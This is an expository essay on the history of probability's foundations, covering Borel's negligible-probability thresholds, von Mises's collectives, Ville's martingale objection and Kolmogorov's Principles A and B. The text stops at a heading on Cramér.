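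In his 1909 paper, Borel explained probability 1 in finite terms. If there is probability 1 that infinitely many successes will occur, he wrote, one can profitably bet at arbitrarily long odds that the number of successes will exceed any fixed number. This replaces one claim about an infinite sequence with many claims about long finite sequences, and each of these claims has a probability close to 1.

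### The single law of chance

Borel connected these probabilities to experience through the strong form of Cournot's principle. He held that a result of the probability calculus deserves to be called objective once its probability is so high that it is practically the same as certainty. Shafer reports that Borel renamed the principle in the 1940s, first to "the fundamental law of chance" and then to "the only law of chance", *la loi unique du hasard*. He had adopted the second name by 1943, when he published *Probabilities and Life*. In that book, as quoted in English in the collection *Félix E Borel* (2019), he wrote that events with a sufficiently small probability never happen, or at least that "we must act, in all circumstances, as if they were impossible".

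The first half of this sentence is a prediction, which a single counterexample would refute, while the second is a rule of conduct, whose followers can tolerate an occasional surprise. Borel seems not to have chosen between them, but the difference matters when we ask how small a probability must be for the principle to apply.

In 1939 Borel gave three thresholds, for the human, terrestrial and cosmic scales. They are far stricter than the 1 in 10,000 that Buffon took from mortality tables. The table below shows them as runs of heads with a fair coin, together with a still smaller threshold that Borel proposed in 1930.

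| Scale | Negligible probability | Run of heads that is at least this improbable |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 10⁻⁶ | 20 |
| Terrestrial | 10⁻¹⁵ | 50 |
| Cosmic | 10⁻⁵⁰ | 167 |
| Universal (1930) | 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | 3,322 |

A person who tosses a coin once a second will wait about 24 days, on average, for the first run of 20 heads, and about 70 million years for a run of 50. So the human threshold is reasonable for someone about to toss a coin 20 times, but not for someone who will keep tossing for a month. The terrestrial threshold has the same weakness on a larger scale. If eight billion people each faced one independent event of probability 10⁻¹⁵ every day for a century, the probability of at least one happening would be about one in four.

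### What could justify a threshold?

These examples suggest choosing a threshold by counting opportunities. Borel apparently did this for the cosmic scale. The blog post *Can Emil Borel's "Single Law of Chance" be used in the Origins debate?* (2014) quotes a summary of his reasoning, which starts from about 10⁹ observable stars and 10²⁰ observations that humans could make on them. The product is 10²⁹, and 10⁻⁵⁰ is far below 1/10²⁹. Even if an event of probability 10⁻⁵⁰ could happen at every observation, the probability of ever seeing one would be at most 10⁻²¹.

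This is a sensible way to choose the number, but it can't justify the principle. The calculation replaces one small probability, 10⁻⁵⁰, with another, 10⁻²¹, and we still have to decide that an event of probability 10⁻²¹ will not happen. The count also depends on what we include as an opportunity, and the acceptable risk may depend on what is at stake. The blog post is part of a dispute over whether creationists can use Borel's law against natural accounts of the origin of life. The number 10⁻⁵⁰ is not enough on its own for any such argument, because somebody still has to single out the event in advance and have good reason to trust the model that gives its probability.

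Borel tried most boldly to remove this dependence on circumstances in his 1930 note on "universally negligible" probabilities. Fabrice Pautot translates the note's opening and conclusion in a question on a physics forum, *Has a discrete/quantum theory of probability based on the Cournot-Borel principle* (2017). Borel looked for a limit below which a probability is negligible in the whole universe, over the greatest stretches of time and space humans can conceive. He set it at 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Probabilities below this may interest the metaphysician, he wrote, but the scientist must treat them as "rigorously equal to zero" and the corresponding phenomena as "absolutely impossible".

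Pautot takes this literally and proposes a new mathematics of probability in which 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ is the smallest unit. That can't work as a general rule of calculation. Each sequence of 3,322 fair coin tosses has a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and if we set these probabilities to zero, their sum is 0 instead of 1. Treating a tiny probability as zero, as Borel does, makes sense only as a rule for applying the theory, after we have calculated the probability of a prespecified event in the ordinary way.

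It is also hard to believe that he had found a constant of nature, since nine years later he accepted 10⁻⁵⁰ as the threshold for the cosmos. But the exact threshold makes no difference in the cases he cared about most. His examples in the note include the irreversibility of many physical processes. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Borel, Émile* includes his parable of an army of monkeys at typewriters, who would sooner reproduce all the books in all the world's libraries than two mixed gases would separate again by random collisions. If each molecule of a gas is equally likely to be in either half of a box, independently of the others, 3,322 molecules are enough to bring the probability that all are in the left half below 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Any visible quantity of gas has far more. The choice of threshold does matter for statisticians and gamblers, who deal with events that are much less improbable.

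### Hadamard's two notions

Borel had a law but no very clear account of how it fitted with the rest of the theory. The analyst Jacques Hadamard, who taught both Fréchet and Paul Lévy, outlined such an account in 1922. He based probability on two notions: perfectly equivalent events, which are equally likely, and very unlikely events.

Nobody can verify the assumption of perfect equivalence. Hadamard gave the example of throwing out a cup of sand. One grain may be more likely than another to hit the ground first because of its size or position, but the probability that any particular grain will be first is negligible, whether or not the grains are exactly equivalent. Hadamard pointed to similar reasoning in Henri Poincaré's work on the motion of three bodies under gravity, where the conclusion does not depend on how one defines the probabilities of the initial states.

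An advantage of arguments from very small probabilities is that they can hold even when the assumed probabilities are somewhat wrong. Someone who mistakes a coin with probability 0.6 of heads for a fair one will underestimate the probability of 167 heads in a row by a factor of more than ten trillion. But the correct probability is still only about 10⁻³⁷, so there is no reason to expect such a run in the next 167 tosses. Other conclusions are less robust. A frequency of heads between 0.45 and 0.55 in 10,000 tosses is practically certain for a fair coin but practically impossible for the 0.6 coin. Hadamard's second notion can therefore make up for small failures of equivalence in some problems, but in others we have to know that the cases are close to equally likely.

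### Lévy: probability as a measurable constant

In his 1925 textbook, Lévy distinguished the roles of Hadamard's two notions, equally likely cases and very unlikely events. Equally likely cases are enough to found the mathematics, but probabilities based only on them are merely subjective. The notion of a very unlikely event gives the results practical significance. Shafer regards Lévy as the clearest advocate of the thesis that probability connects to the world only through this notion. Kolmogorov, who cited Lévy's book and spent a good deal of time talking with him in France, included a similar rule as Principle B in 1933.

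Lévy's account of a coin begins with someone who judges heads and tails equally likely because the coin is symmetrical. The rules of the calculus then give a very small probability to a large gap between the frequency of heads and ½ in a long series of tosses. This probability still rests only on the person's own judgement. By treating the very unlikely gap as impossible, the person obtains a prediction that the tosses can contradict. If the frequency turns out to be 0.6, the judgement was wrong. By the same reasoning, we can use the observed frequency to measure a probability we don't know at the start. Lévy concluded that objective probability is a physical constant, entirely analogous to length or weight. We know what a length is because we can measure it to a reasonable approximation, and the same is true of a probability.

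Lévy (1954), in *The foundations of the calculus of probabilities*, a lecture at the École Polytechnique, explained which subjective probabilities can become objective in this way. If John, Paul and Peter were candidates in an election, he might express his ignorance by giving each a one-in-three chance, but he wouldn't expect each to win about a third of the time if they competed repeatedly. Becoming objective takes a positive reason for treating the cases as equal, which the identical shapes of cards or the faces of a die provide. An irregular die lacks this symmetry, but Lévy thought each face still has a definite probability, which we can find only by experiment. The longer the experiment lasts, the more precisely we can find it.

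The comparison with length is helpful, but we can check a ruler against a more accurate instrument, whereas we have to check a probability estimated from tosses against more tosses. It is itself only practically certain that those tosses will give an accurate result. Lévy did not deny this. He said that everything rests on the notion of a very unlikely event, and that common sense obliges us to accept this notion although we can't demonstrate that it is objective. Letters drawn at random could reproduce the text of his lecture, but nobody in the audience thought he had written it that way.

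Lévy's best argument was that the rest of science relies on the same principle without stating it. Five points determine an ellipse, but astronomers found that hundreds of observed positions of each known planet lay close to one. They concluded that they had found a law, since chance could not have produced such agreement. Lévy argued that no experimental law would have any value if we refused to reason like this. His argument doesn't prove Cournot's principle, but anyone who rejects the principle because improbable events remain possible must explain why the same objection does not apply to Kepler's law of elliptical orbits.

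The argument supports the word "only" less clearly. Lévy showed that we need improbable events to check a probability against experience. But people can also use probabilities without checking them. Cournot's two gamblers, for example, needed only their shared ignorance of the dice to agree on fair stakes. Lévy could answer that we learn about the gamblers from such stakes, not about the dice, and this seems right if the question is what makes a probability objective.

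He also limited how often we may apply the principle. In a single experiment, we can neglect a very unlikely case on which we have fixed our attention. But we can't neglect all such cases together, or repeat the operation too often "without expecting a certain percentage of disappointments", because a small probability multiplied by a large enough number is no longer negligible. This qualification is necessary, but it means the strong form of the principle can't be literally true of every improbable event that anyone ever singles out.

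### The empirical law of chance

The weak form is only that improbable events happen rarely, so it allows for these disappointments. The Italian mathematician Guido Castelnuovo built his 1919 textbook on a closely related principle, the "empirical law of chance" (*la legge empirica del caso*). According to this law, when we repeat a trial many times under identical conditions, the relative frequency of each possible event gradually comes to equal its probability, and the approximation usually improves with more trials.

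Castelnuovo knew that this law and the weak form support each other. If improbable events happen rarely, then, by Bernoulli's theorem, the frequency in a long series is rarely far from the probability. Conversely, if frequencies are usually close to probabilities, an event with a probability near 0 will usually have a frequency near 0, which is the weak form. Castelnuovo put the general law first because it suits the popular idea that probability is frequency. Fréchet and the sociologist Maurice Halbwachs followed him in their textbook of 1924.

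Shafer and Vovk point out that the difficulty is the word "usually". Suppose we throw an irregular die 10,000 times and get 2,100 sixes. Kolmogorov's bound for a series of this length gives a probability above 0.9999 that the frequency of sixes will fall within 0.02 of the true probability. The weak form then implies that, among many such series, very few will miss by more. It doesn't imply that the frequency in this series is within 0.02, so we can't yet conclude that the probability of a six is between 0.19 and 0.23.

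An insurer who makes thousands of such estimates may be satisfied with a method that usually works. Fréchet also wanted to use a particular series of throws to draw a conclusion about the particular die thrown. Like Lévy, he held that probability is a physical constant that we measure by relative frequency, but he preferred the weak form of Cournot's principle. He needed the strong form too, to apply a statement about what usually happens to the one series he had observed.

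Kolmogorov wrote in 1956 that this last step is reasonable only if we have some reason to assume that the particular case "has no special features" that set it apart from the other possible ones. Richard von Mises had already tried in 1919 to build a similar requirement into the definition of probability.

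## Von Mises: defining probability as a limiting frequency

Von Mises, an Austrian applied mathematician, wanted probability theory to be an empirical science like mechanics. Its subject would be random sequences, as lines and planes are the subject of geometry. He called such a sequence a collective and defined an event's probability as the limit of its relative frequency in the collective. With this definition, nobody has to explain why frequencies approach probabilities, so the theory seems not to need Cournot's principle.

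### The two axioms

A collective is an infinite sequence of outcomes. For a coin, we can write 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen (2009), in *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness*, give the axioms for this case:

- **Axiom I.** As the number of tosses grows, the relative frequency of heads converges to a number p.
- **Axiom II.** If a selection rule picks out an infinite subsequence, the relative frequency of heads in it converges to the same p.

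A selection rule determines whether to pick each toss without using the result of that toss or any later one. Two examples are "pick every toss whose number is prime" and "pick every toss that comes right after heads". "Pick every toss that lands heads" is not a selection rule, because it uses the result of the toss itself.

Suppose twelve tosses give 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 1 1 0 0, where 1 is heads. The tosses right after heads are the 3rd, 4th, 6th, 9th, 10th and 11th, with results 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0. Half of them are heads, as in the whole series. In the alternating sequence 101010…, the frequency of heads converges to ½, so the sequence satisfies Axiom I. But every toss after a 1 is a 0, so the same rule selects only tails, and the frequency of heads among the selected tosses is 0. Axiom II therefore excludes the alternating sequence. A gambler who bet on tails after each heads would win every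 time. Von Mises thought experience supported Axiom II, because people had taken countless betting systems to Monte Carlo and none had worked in the long run.

Axiom II also implies that repeated tosses are independent, which Kolmogorov's axioms do not. In a collective, heads make up a share p of all tosses and, by Axiom II, a share p of the tosses that follow heads. So the share of all tosses that are heads and follow heads is p × p, which agrees with the product measure. Von Mises's calculus derives new collectives from old ones in this way. For example, we can cut a collective into groups of three tosses and record the majority result of each group. If p = 0.6, the limiting frequency of heads in the new collective is 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648.

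### Do collectives exist?

Von Mises had not proved that any sequence satisfies both axioms. Zaffora Blando (2015), in *From von Mises' Impossibility of a Gambling System to Probabilistic Martingales*, describes an argument by the German mathematician Erich Kamke that none does. Take any sequence with infinitely many heads and infinitely many tails, and suppose the heads are tosses 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on. Then the rule "pick tosses 2, 3, 5, 8, …" is stated using only toss numbers, and it picks only heads.

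Kamke's rule seems illegitimate because nobody could write the list without knowing the results, but von Mises had been too vague about selection rules to exclude it. Arthur Copeland, Hans Reichenbach and Karl Popper each proposed, in effect, to allow only rules that select a trial when the last few outcomes match a fixed pattern. Von Mises rejected this proposal because it is easy to write an algorithm that generates a sequence satisfying all these rules, and he would not call a predictable sequence random.

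Abraham Wald, a mathematician in Vienna, found a repair that von Mises accepted. In 1936 he announced that for any countable list of selection rules and any p strictly between 0 and 1, there are infinitely many collectives with limiting frequency p. He thought a countable list was enough because any logical system has only countably many formulas in which to state a rule.

Wald's construction is simple when the list is finite. Suppose it contains two rules, "pick the odd-numbered tosses" and "pick the tosses right after heads". Each toss then belongs to one of four classes, depending on whether both rules pick it, only the first, only the second, or neither. We choose the results so that they alternate 1, 0, 1, 0, … within each class. This gives a pattern of eight tosses that repeats forever:

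| Toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-numbered? | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Right after heads? | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Result | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Heads minus tails so far | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Each class has a limiting frequency of ½. Each rule picks two whole classes, so the frequency in its subsequence is also ½. For an infinite list of rules, Wald added new rules one at a time, far enough apart that adding them doesn't affect the limit.

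The sequence in the table is a collective only for those two rules, and picking every eighth toss changes the limiting frequency of heads. In 1940 the American logician Alonzo Church proposed a less arbitrary list, all the rules that an algorithm can carry out. He pointed out that a roulette player can't use a system that nobody can calculate, even if it exists mathematically. There are only countably many algorithms, so Wald's theorem guarantees that collectives exist for Church's list too. But no algorithm can generate one, because we could then use that algorithm to pick out only the heads.

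These repairs answer the charge of inconsistency and bring von Mises's theory closer to Cournot's principle than it first appears. Kamke chose his selection rule by looking at the outcomes, whereas von Mises has to fix the rules independently of them, just as users of Cournot's principle have to specify the improbable event in advance.

### Ville's gambler

In the table, heads never fall behind tails. With a fair coin, each side will fall behind the other infinitely often with probability 1. The French mathematician Jean Ville, who had heard Wald speak in Vienna, announced in 1936 that selection rules can't guarantee this behavior, and he published the proof in 1939. He showed that for any countable list of rules, there is a collective with limit ½ in which heads never fall behind tails.

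*Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (2009) points out that Wald's construction gives such a sequence as a by-product. Every class starts with a 1 (heads) and then alternates, so heads never fall behind tails in any class, and therefore never in the whole sequence. *Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Jean Ville* also starts from the finite construction and extends it to an infinite list.

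Zaffora Blando explains how a gambler can exploit this. There are two cases:

- **The lead of heads over tails grows without limit.** The gambler can stake the same sum on heads at every toss. Since heads never fall behind, this never loses the starting capital, and the winnings grow without limit.
- **The lead keeps returning to some lowest level.** After a certain toss, the lead never drops below that level. Whenever it is at that level, the next toss must be heads, so the gambler can safely bet everything.

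The gambler doesn't know which case applies, what the lowest level is, or when it is reached. But there are only countably many possibilities, so the gambler can set aside part of the starting capital for each. One part will grow without limit, and no part can lose more than it started with. Ville called such a strategy, in which the stakes can vary, a martingale.

Selection rules miss the first case because they test only the average result per toss. If heads lead by 100 after 10,000 tosses and by 1,000 after a million, the gambler has won 1,000 stakes, but the frequency of heads has fallen from 0.505 to 0.5005, as we would expect if the limit is ½.

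Wald complained that people who had criticised collectives for excluding some sequences were now criticising them for not excluding enough. Von Mises accepted the theorem but saw no reason to change his theory. Zaffora Blando reports that the logician Michiel van Lambalgen later defended this response, arguing that von Mises wanted only enough randomness to recover the usual rules of probability from frequencies, and so did not need collectives to have every property that has probability 1.

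This defence works for the calculus, but not for von Mises's claim that his second axiom rules out gambling systems. It also leaves out predictions that a follower of Cournot's principle would make. The probability that heads never fall behind in 10,000 tosses of a fair coin is about 0.008, and for a million tosses it is about 0.0008. Someone who takes 1/1000 as the threshold would predict that heads will fall behind at some point in a million tosses. Ville had learned Cournot's principle as a student in France, and according to Bienvenu and colleagues this is why he thought von Mises paid too much attention to frequencies. He then showed that betting strategies can exclude any event of probability 0, and this result later became the basis of a betting version of the principle.

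### The Geneva colloquium

In October 1937 most of the world's leading probabilists met in Geneva, at a meeting chaired by Fréchet. Wald presented his existence proof, and the others accepted it. But Shafer and Vovk list Fréchet, Lévy, Harald Cramér, Bruno de Finetti and William Feller among those who spoke against collectives as a foundation for probability. Wald answered particular criticisms, but nobody seems to have defended von Mises's general view. Von Mises was absent and sent written comments.

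Fréchet used Ville's result as part of his case, although few people seem to have understood Ville's alternative. Von Mises admitted that he did not understand it, and Lévy wrote in 1964 that he had never quite grasped Ville's definition of a martingale. So Ville's objection is unlikely to have decided the matter, though later writers often treat it as fatal.

Convenience probably counted for more. By the 1950s almost all probability theorists used Kolmogorov's axioms, which let them start from a probability measure without first constructing a collective. This convenience is a good reason to prefer the axioms as mathematics, but it doesn't explain how probabilities relate to actual tosses.

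### Infinite limits and finite records

Every finite record of tosses is compatible with every limit, which already restricted what Borel's strong law could predict. This is a bigger problem for von Mises, because he defines probability as the limit. Axiom II does not help, because under Church's definition we can put any finite series in front of a collective and still have a collective. The Russian statistician Evgeny Slutsky had objected in 1922 that a series of independent trials has properties in its early stages that the existence of a limit does not guarantee.

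Von Mises replied that every exact science idealises. Geometers study lines without thickness, and nobody objects that such lines do not exist. But measuring a table to the nearest millimetre tells us roughly how long it is, whereas if we observe a frequency of 0.6 in 10,000 tosses, we cannot infer anything about the limit from the two axioms alone. We also have to assume that the observed frequency is already close to the limit.

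Bernoulli's theorem does not provide this assumption. If we divide a collective into blocks of 10,000 tosses, the theorem bounds the share of blocks with misleading frequencies. But that share is itself a limiting frequency, and the block we observed could be one of the misleading ones, as with the weak form of Cournot's principle.

After receiving the Geneva proceedings in 1939, Kolmogorov wrote to Fréchet and distinguished three theories. One uses very large finite collectives with approximately stable frequencies. He called it "the only one to reflect experience truthfully", but thought it impossible to define in purely mathematical terms. Another uses infinite collectives and idealises the finite theory. The last is his own axiomatic theory. He thought we could derive its practical value directly from the finite theory, without infinite collectives.

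A finite version is hard to define because in any finite series with both heads and tails, a rule that picks a single toss gives a frequency of 0 or 1. A definition therefore has to specify which rules to allow, how many tosses they must pick and how much the frequency may vary. Kolmogorov found a way to do this only in 1962. In *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction*, Vovk (2025), who was Kolmogorov's student in the 1980s, recalls him remarking that we can see only finite sequences around us.

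### The single case

Von Mises denied that single events have probabilities. He wrote that his theory had nothing to do with whether Germany would someday be at war with Liberia. Buffon's man of fifty-six belongs to both the collective of all men his age and the collective of healthy men his age, which have different death rates. Von Mises did not have to say which rate was the man's own probability of dying, because he held that a single man's death has no probability.

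This is consistent, but a series of 10,000 tosses is also a single case if we make it only once, so von Mises can't predict that its frequency will be near ½. Shafer sees Axiom II as von Mises's precise version of the requirement that a particular case have no special features. But the axiom applies only to infinite subsequences, so Shafer concludes that we still need a principle for a single trial, namely Cournot's.

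### A frequency theory without infinity

In *A unified interpretation of probability*, Vervoort (2026) defends von Mises but replaces the infinite limit with a margin of error, δ. An outcome has a probability only if we can repeat an experiment under the same conditions and its relative frequency settles down to within δ of a constant. The probability, to within δ, is then the frequency in a long enough series. The conditions include the object, whatever sets it in motion and whatever registers the result. When we throw a die, these are the die, the hand and the table.

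One attraction of this account is that it treats stable frequencies as something to discover rather than assume. Vervoort describes experiments in which oil droplets "walk" across a vibrating oil film. Physicists can measure stable probabilities for where a droplet will go, but only within narrow ranges of droplet size, viscosity and vibration. Outside those ranges, the droplet may move erratically or sink into the film.

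Vervoort also defends von Mises's original limits against the philosopher Alan Hájek, who objects that a frequency in a merely hypothetical infinite series is no longer empirical. Vervoort replies that physicists define an electric field by the force that would act on a small charge placed there. This is a fair answer to the objection about hypothetical cases, but it does not explain how we can learn about the limit from a finite record. The margin δ is supposed to avoid that problem.

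Vervoort drops Axiom II as superfluous, citing Donald Gillies's proof that stable frequencies are enough to derive Kolmogorov's axioms. But those axioms do not include independence. In the alternating sequence 101010…, heads have a stable frequency of ½, so the product rule gives two heads in a row a probability of ¼, but they never occur. Vervoort can reasonably treat independence as a further hypothesis and test it by counting pairs, but Axiom II was then not superfluous, because dropping it requires this extra hypothesis.

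The margin of error, δ, causes a more serious difficulty. Vervoort suggests that δ is typically of the order of 1/√n, which is 0.01 for 10,000 tosses. If the coin is fair and the tosses are independent, about one series in 22 will miss ½ by more than that. A larger δ makes such misses rarer but never impossible. So even if the conditions are exactly right, it is only very probable that the measured frequency will be within δ of ½.

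When a frequency does not settle down, Vervoort advises looking for a change in the conditions, as a physicist would if a steady magnetic field suddenly seemed to jump. This advice is sensible only if we have already applied Cournot's principle and decided that so large a deviation would not happen by chance.

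## Kolmogorov's two principles of 1933

Kolmogorov based his account of how probability applies to the world largely on von Mises, but he left out infinite collectives and added the strong form of Cournot's principle. The account takes up two pages of the *Grundbegriffe*, the 1933 monograph that contains his axioms. He told readers interested only in the mathematics that they could skip these pages. Shafer and Vovk consider them his most thorough explanation of his philosophy.

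The two pages come between the fifth axiom and the sixth, so they concern only the axioms for finitely many events. Kolmogorov wanted to show where these axioms come from as well as how to apply them. Vovk notes that in October 1932 Kolmogorov first titled the section "Empirische Begründung der Axiome" (empirical foundation of the axioms).

### From repeatable conditions to a probability

Kolmogorov starts from a set of conditions that we can repeat as often as we like. In his example, someone tosses a coin twice. We list all the outcomes that we regard beforehand as possible, although some may never occur. An event is a set of these outcomes, and it happens when the actual outcome belongs to that set.

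Numbers enter only at the end. "Under certain conditions, which we shall not discuss here", Kolmogorov writes, we may assume that an event A has a number P(A) with two properties:

- **Principle A.** Suppose we repeat the conditions a large number of times, n, and A happens m times. Then we can be practically certain that m/n will be very close to P(A).
- **Principle B.** Suppose P(A) is very small. Then we can be practically certain that A will not happen if we realise the conditions only once.

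Principle B is the strong form of Cournot's principle. Principle A resembles von Mises's first axiom, with a large finite number of trials in place of an infinite sequence. Kolmogorov did not mention that the event must be chosen beforehand, but Vovk takes this to be implicit in both principles.

Kolmogorov also gave no figure for "very small". *External observer reflections on QBism* (2015) calls this a subjective element in Principle B, since somebody has to set the level, but adds that people who used the principle still treated probability as objective. A subjective threshold is compatible with objective probability. A casino may demand more certainty than a hobbyist before relying on a prediction about a coin, but both can start from the same probability of 0.5, and both can learn from the tosses that they were wrong.

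The phrase "under certain conditions" reflects Kolmogorov's view that not every uncertain event has a probability. Shafer and Vovk suspect that he had in mind the three sources of probabilities that von Mises recognised: gambling devices, statistical phenomena and physical theory. They also quote a 1951 encyclopedia article in which he called the existence of a definite probability "a hypothesis which must be verified or justified in each individual case".

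This hypothesis can fail because we can't repeat the conditions, as in von Mises's example of a war between Germany and Liberia, or because we repeat them and find no stable frequency. If the only condition is that somebody drops a drawing pin, with no rule about the height or the floor, the share of pins that land point up may keep drifting as people change how they drop them.

### Deriving the axioms from frequencies

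Kolmogorov uses Principle A to motivate his first five axioms. Suppose we repeat the double toss 1,000 times and get HH 251 times and TT 247 times. The two tosses then agree 498 times, and the frequency of agreement is 0.251 + 0.247 = 0.498. Frequencies add in this way for any two events that can't happen together. They also lie between 0 and 1, and the event that contains every possible outcome has frequency 1. If probabilities are the numbers that frequencies approximate in long series, Kolmogorov says, it seems "appropriate" to give them the same properties. These properties are the second half of Axiom III and Axioms IV and V.

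We can make the argument for addition more exact. Suppose A and B exclude each other, and a series is long enough that the frequencies of A, of B and of "A or B" are each within 0.001 of their probabilities. Then P(A ∪ B) differs from P(A) + P(B) by at most 0.003. In longer series we can replace 0.001 with any smaller positive number, so P(A ∪ B) must equal P(A) + P(B).

Frequencies give less support to Axioms I and II, under which the events that have probabilities form a field. Kolmogorov wrote only that we may "in general" assume this. For example, one lamp might be on every other second, while a second lamp copies it for ten seconds, does the opposite for a hundred, copies it again for a thousand, and so on. Each lamp is on half the time, but the share of seconds in which both are on keeps swinging between roughly 0.05 and 0.45. By the standard of Principle A, "the first lamp is on" and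 "the second lamp is on" each have probability ½, but "both lamps are on" has no probability.

The derivation does not cover Axiom VI, which is equivalent to countable additivity. In the argument for addition, the possible error was 0.001 for each frequency. For ten mutually exclusive events it grows to 0.011, but longer series can still make it as small as we like. For an infinite list of events, the errors may add up to a large amount however small each one is. So Principle A does not justify countable additivity, and Kolmogorov adopted Axiom VI only because it had proved useful.

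Kolmogorov was also cautious about the events that his Axiom VI brings in. When we extend a field to contain all the infinite combinations of its events, the new members are in general "merely ideal events to which nothing corresponds in the outside world". One of these is the event that the frequency of heads in an endless series of tosses converges to ½. He still allowed such events in calculations that end with the probability of something observable. This is reasonable, because he could prove that the extension leaves the probabilities of the original events unchanged. But the proof assumes that these probabilities already satisfy Axiom VI, and we can't check that with any series of trials.

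### Many practical certainties at once

Kolmogorov added two remarks. Remark I limits how far we can combine practical certainties. If two statements are each practically certain, he wrote, we may treat both together as practically certain, though a little less so. But if there are very many such statements, we can conclude nothing from the practical certainty of each about whether all of them are true.

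For example, if two statements each have probability 0.999, both are true with probability at least 0.998. For a thousand such statements that are independent, the probability that all are true is about 0.37, and for ten thousand it is about 0.00005. We can therefore be practically certain that at least one of the ten thousand is false, even though we are practically certain of each one individually.

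Kolmogorov applied Remark I to his own Principle A. If we carry out a very large number of series of n trials each, it does not follow that the frequency will be close to the probability in every series. Vovk finds the remark uncontroversial and regards it as a version of the requirement that we choose the event in advance. Someone who picks out an improbable event only after seeing it happen is relying on a whole collection of practical certainties at once. The remark also blocks the lottery paradox, in which each ticket is practically certain to lose but one of them must win.

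### Why two principles?

Borel and Lévy needed only Principle B, because they thought they could derive Principle A from it. The derivation has four steps:

1. Treat n repetitions of the experiment as one trial of a larger experiment.
2. Describe the larger experiment by the product measure Pⁿ.
3. Consider the event that m/n misses P(A) by more than some small margin ε. By Bernoulli's theorem, this event has a very small probability under Pⁿ if n is large enough.
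4. Apply Principle B to the larger experiment. We can be practically certain that this event will not happen, which means that m/n will be within ε of P(A).

This is correct, but it requires three assumptions that Kolmogorov's two pages do not contain. The first is that Principle B holds for the larger experiment as well as for the original one. In a single coin toss, heads and tails both have probability 0.5, which isn't small, so Principle B has no consequences. It would also have none if the probability of heads were 0.6. To give the number 0.5 any empirical content, we need either Principle A or the assumption that Principle B applies to many tosses treated as one trial.

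Vovk calls this permission "B-combinability". The simplest explanation for why Kolmogorov stated two principles would be that he did not assume it. Vovk objects that probability theory would then have very few applications. Kolmogorov's own example also counts against this explanation, since a double toss already combines two tosses, and it would be strange to allow combining two but not ten thousand. His requirement that we can repeat the conditions does set some limit on what we can combine. Shafer and Vovk point out that we may be able to restart a system many times from the same state and see what it does next, but be able to run its whole history only once.

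The second assumption is that the trials are independent, or nearly so. Independence in pairs is enough for the derivation, because Chebyshev's inequality uses only the variance of m, and variances add whenever the trials are pairwise independent. To show that this condition is weaker than full independence, Kolmogorov repeats an example by the mathematician Sergei Bernstein with four equally likely outcomes, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the events {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {1, 4}. Each event has probability ½ and any two happen together with probability ¼, as independence requires. But all three happen together with probability ¼, whereas full independence would require ⅛.

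However, even a slight dependence between all the pairs can invalidate the derivation. Suppose a bag contains two coins that look the same, one with probability 0.45 of heads and the other with 0.55. Someone draws a coin at random and tosses it a million times. Each toss has probability ½ of heads, and a head on one toss raises the probability of heads on any other toss only to 0.505. But the frequency of heads will almost certainly be close to 0.45 or 0.55, not ½.

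This example is consistent with Principle A, but it shows that the probability of heads depends on what we count as repeating the conditions. If the conditions include drawing a coin, we have to draw again before every toss, and then the frequency of heads will be close to ½. If they begin after the draw, the probability of heads was 0.45 or 0.55 all along, and we did not know which. Vovk presumes that the repetitions in Principle A are independent, but Kolmogorov did not say so, and he defined independence only three sections later.

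The third assumption is that the model stays accurate enough when we extend it to long series. If we again model a coin with a true probability of heads of 0.501 as fair, the model gives a probability above 0.999999 that the frequency of heads in 25 million tosses will lie between 0.4995 and 0.5005. For the actual coin, that probability is below 0.000001. Shafer and Vovk suggest that such doubts about accuracy and independence may justify Kolmogorov's stating Principle A separately.

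But inaccuracy does less damage to this derivation than to other uses of Principle B. To obtain Principle A, we need only predict that the frequency will be close to 0.5, say within 0.01, and that prediction is still practically certain for the coin with probability 0.501. The inaccuracy is a good reason to distrust the model's more precise predictions about 25 million tosses, but not its cruder ones.

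### Measuring a probability

Another explanation is that Kolmogorov wanted to use Principle A to motivate the axioms. He couldn't do this if he derived Principle A from Principle B and Bernoulli's theorem, because that theorem is itself a consequence of the axioms. Shafer and Vovk compare his approach with that of Hadamard and Lévy, who derived the rules of probability from equally likely cases and then used very unlikely events to connect the rules with the world. Kolmogorov replaced the equally likely cases with frequencies but otherwise kept their approach.

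In August 2026 Vovk returned to the question of why Kolmogorov stated Principle A separately. He considers several explanations, including the absence of combinability and of independence. The one he finds most convincing is that, even if we can derive Principle A from Principle B, we still need it to give probability an operational meaning, that is, to specify in principle how to measure a probability. The measurement then motivates the axioms. Vovk adds that philosophers of science no longer require every theoretical term to have an operational meaning, but that it may have been important to Kolmogorov. He also suggests that stating Principle A separately may have helped Kolmogorov's students in Dnipro, where he had lectured on the material before writing the book.

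In both accounts, Principle A motivates the axioms. They differ mainly in how much importance they give to the gaps in the derivation, since Vovk finds it natural to apply Principle B to combined experiments. Vovk's explanation fits the text well, because Kolmogorov derives the axioms immediately after stating the two principles and uses only the first. Kolmogorov's original title for the section also referred to this derivation.

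Principle A is incomplete as a method of measurement, though, because it doesn't specify how many trials are "a large number" or how close "very close" is. Galvan argues for this reason that a principle linking probability directly to frequency can't replace Cournot's principle. Someone who accepts only Principle A and observes a frequency of 0.6 in 10,000 tosses doesn't know whether 10,000 is enough. Bernoulli's theorem and Principle B together rule out an error greater than 0.02 in a series of this length, so we need Principle B to judge how good the measurement is.

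Shafer and Vovk also suggest that Kolmogorov may have been translating von Mises's two axioms into finite terms. Principle A clearly corresponds to the first axiom. The second axiom rules out any selection rule that picks out an unusual subsequence. A finite counterpart might be that we can't single out an unusual trial, which for an event with very small probability means a trial on which the event happens.

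If Kolmogorov intended Principle B in this way, it is much weaker than the axiom it replaces. Von Mises's second axiom excludes the alternating series HTHTHT…, but Kolmogorov's principles exclude it only if we apply them to pairs of tosses of a fair coin, as in his example, and not just to single tosses. This is another reason to think that he meant his principles to cover combined experiments.

### Cramér's version

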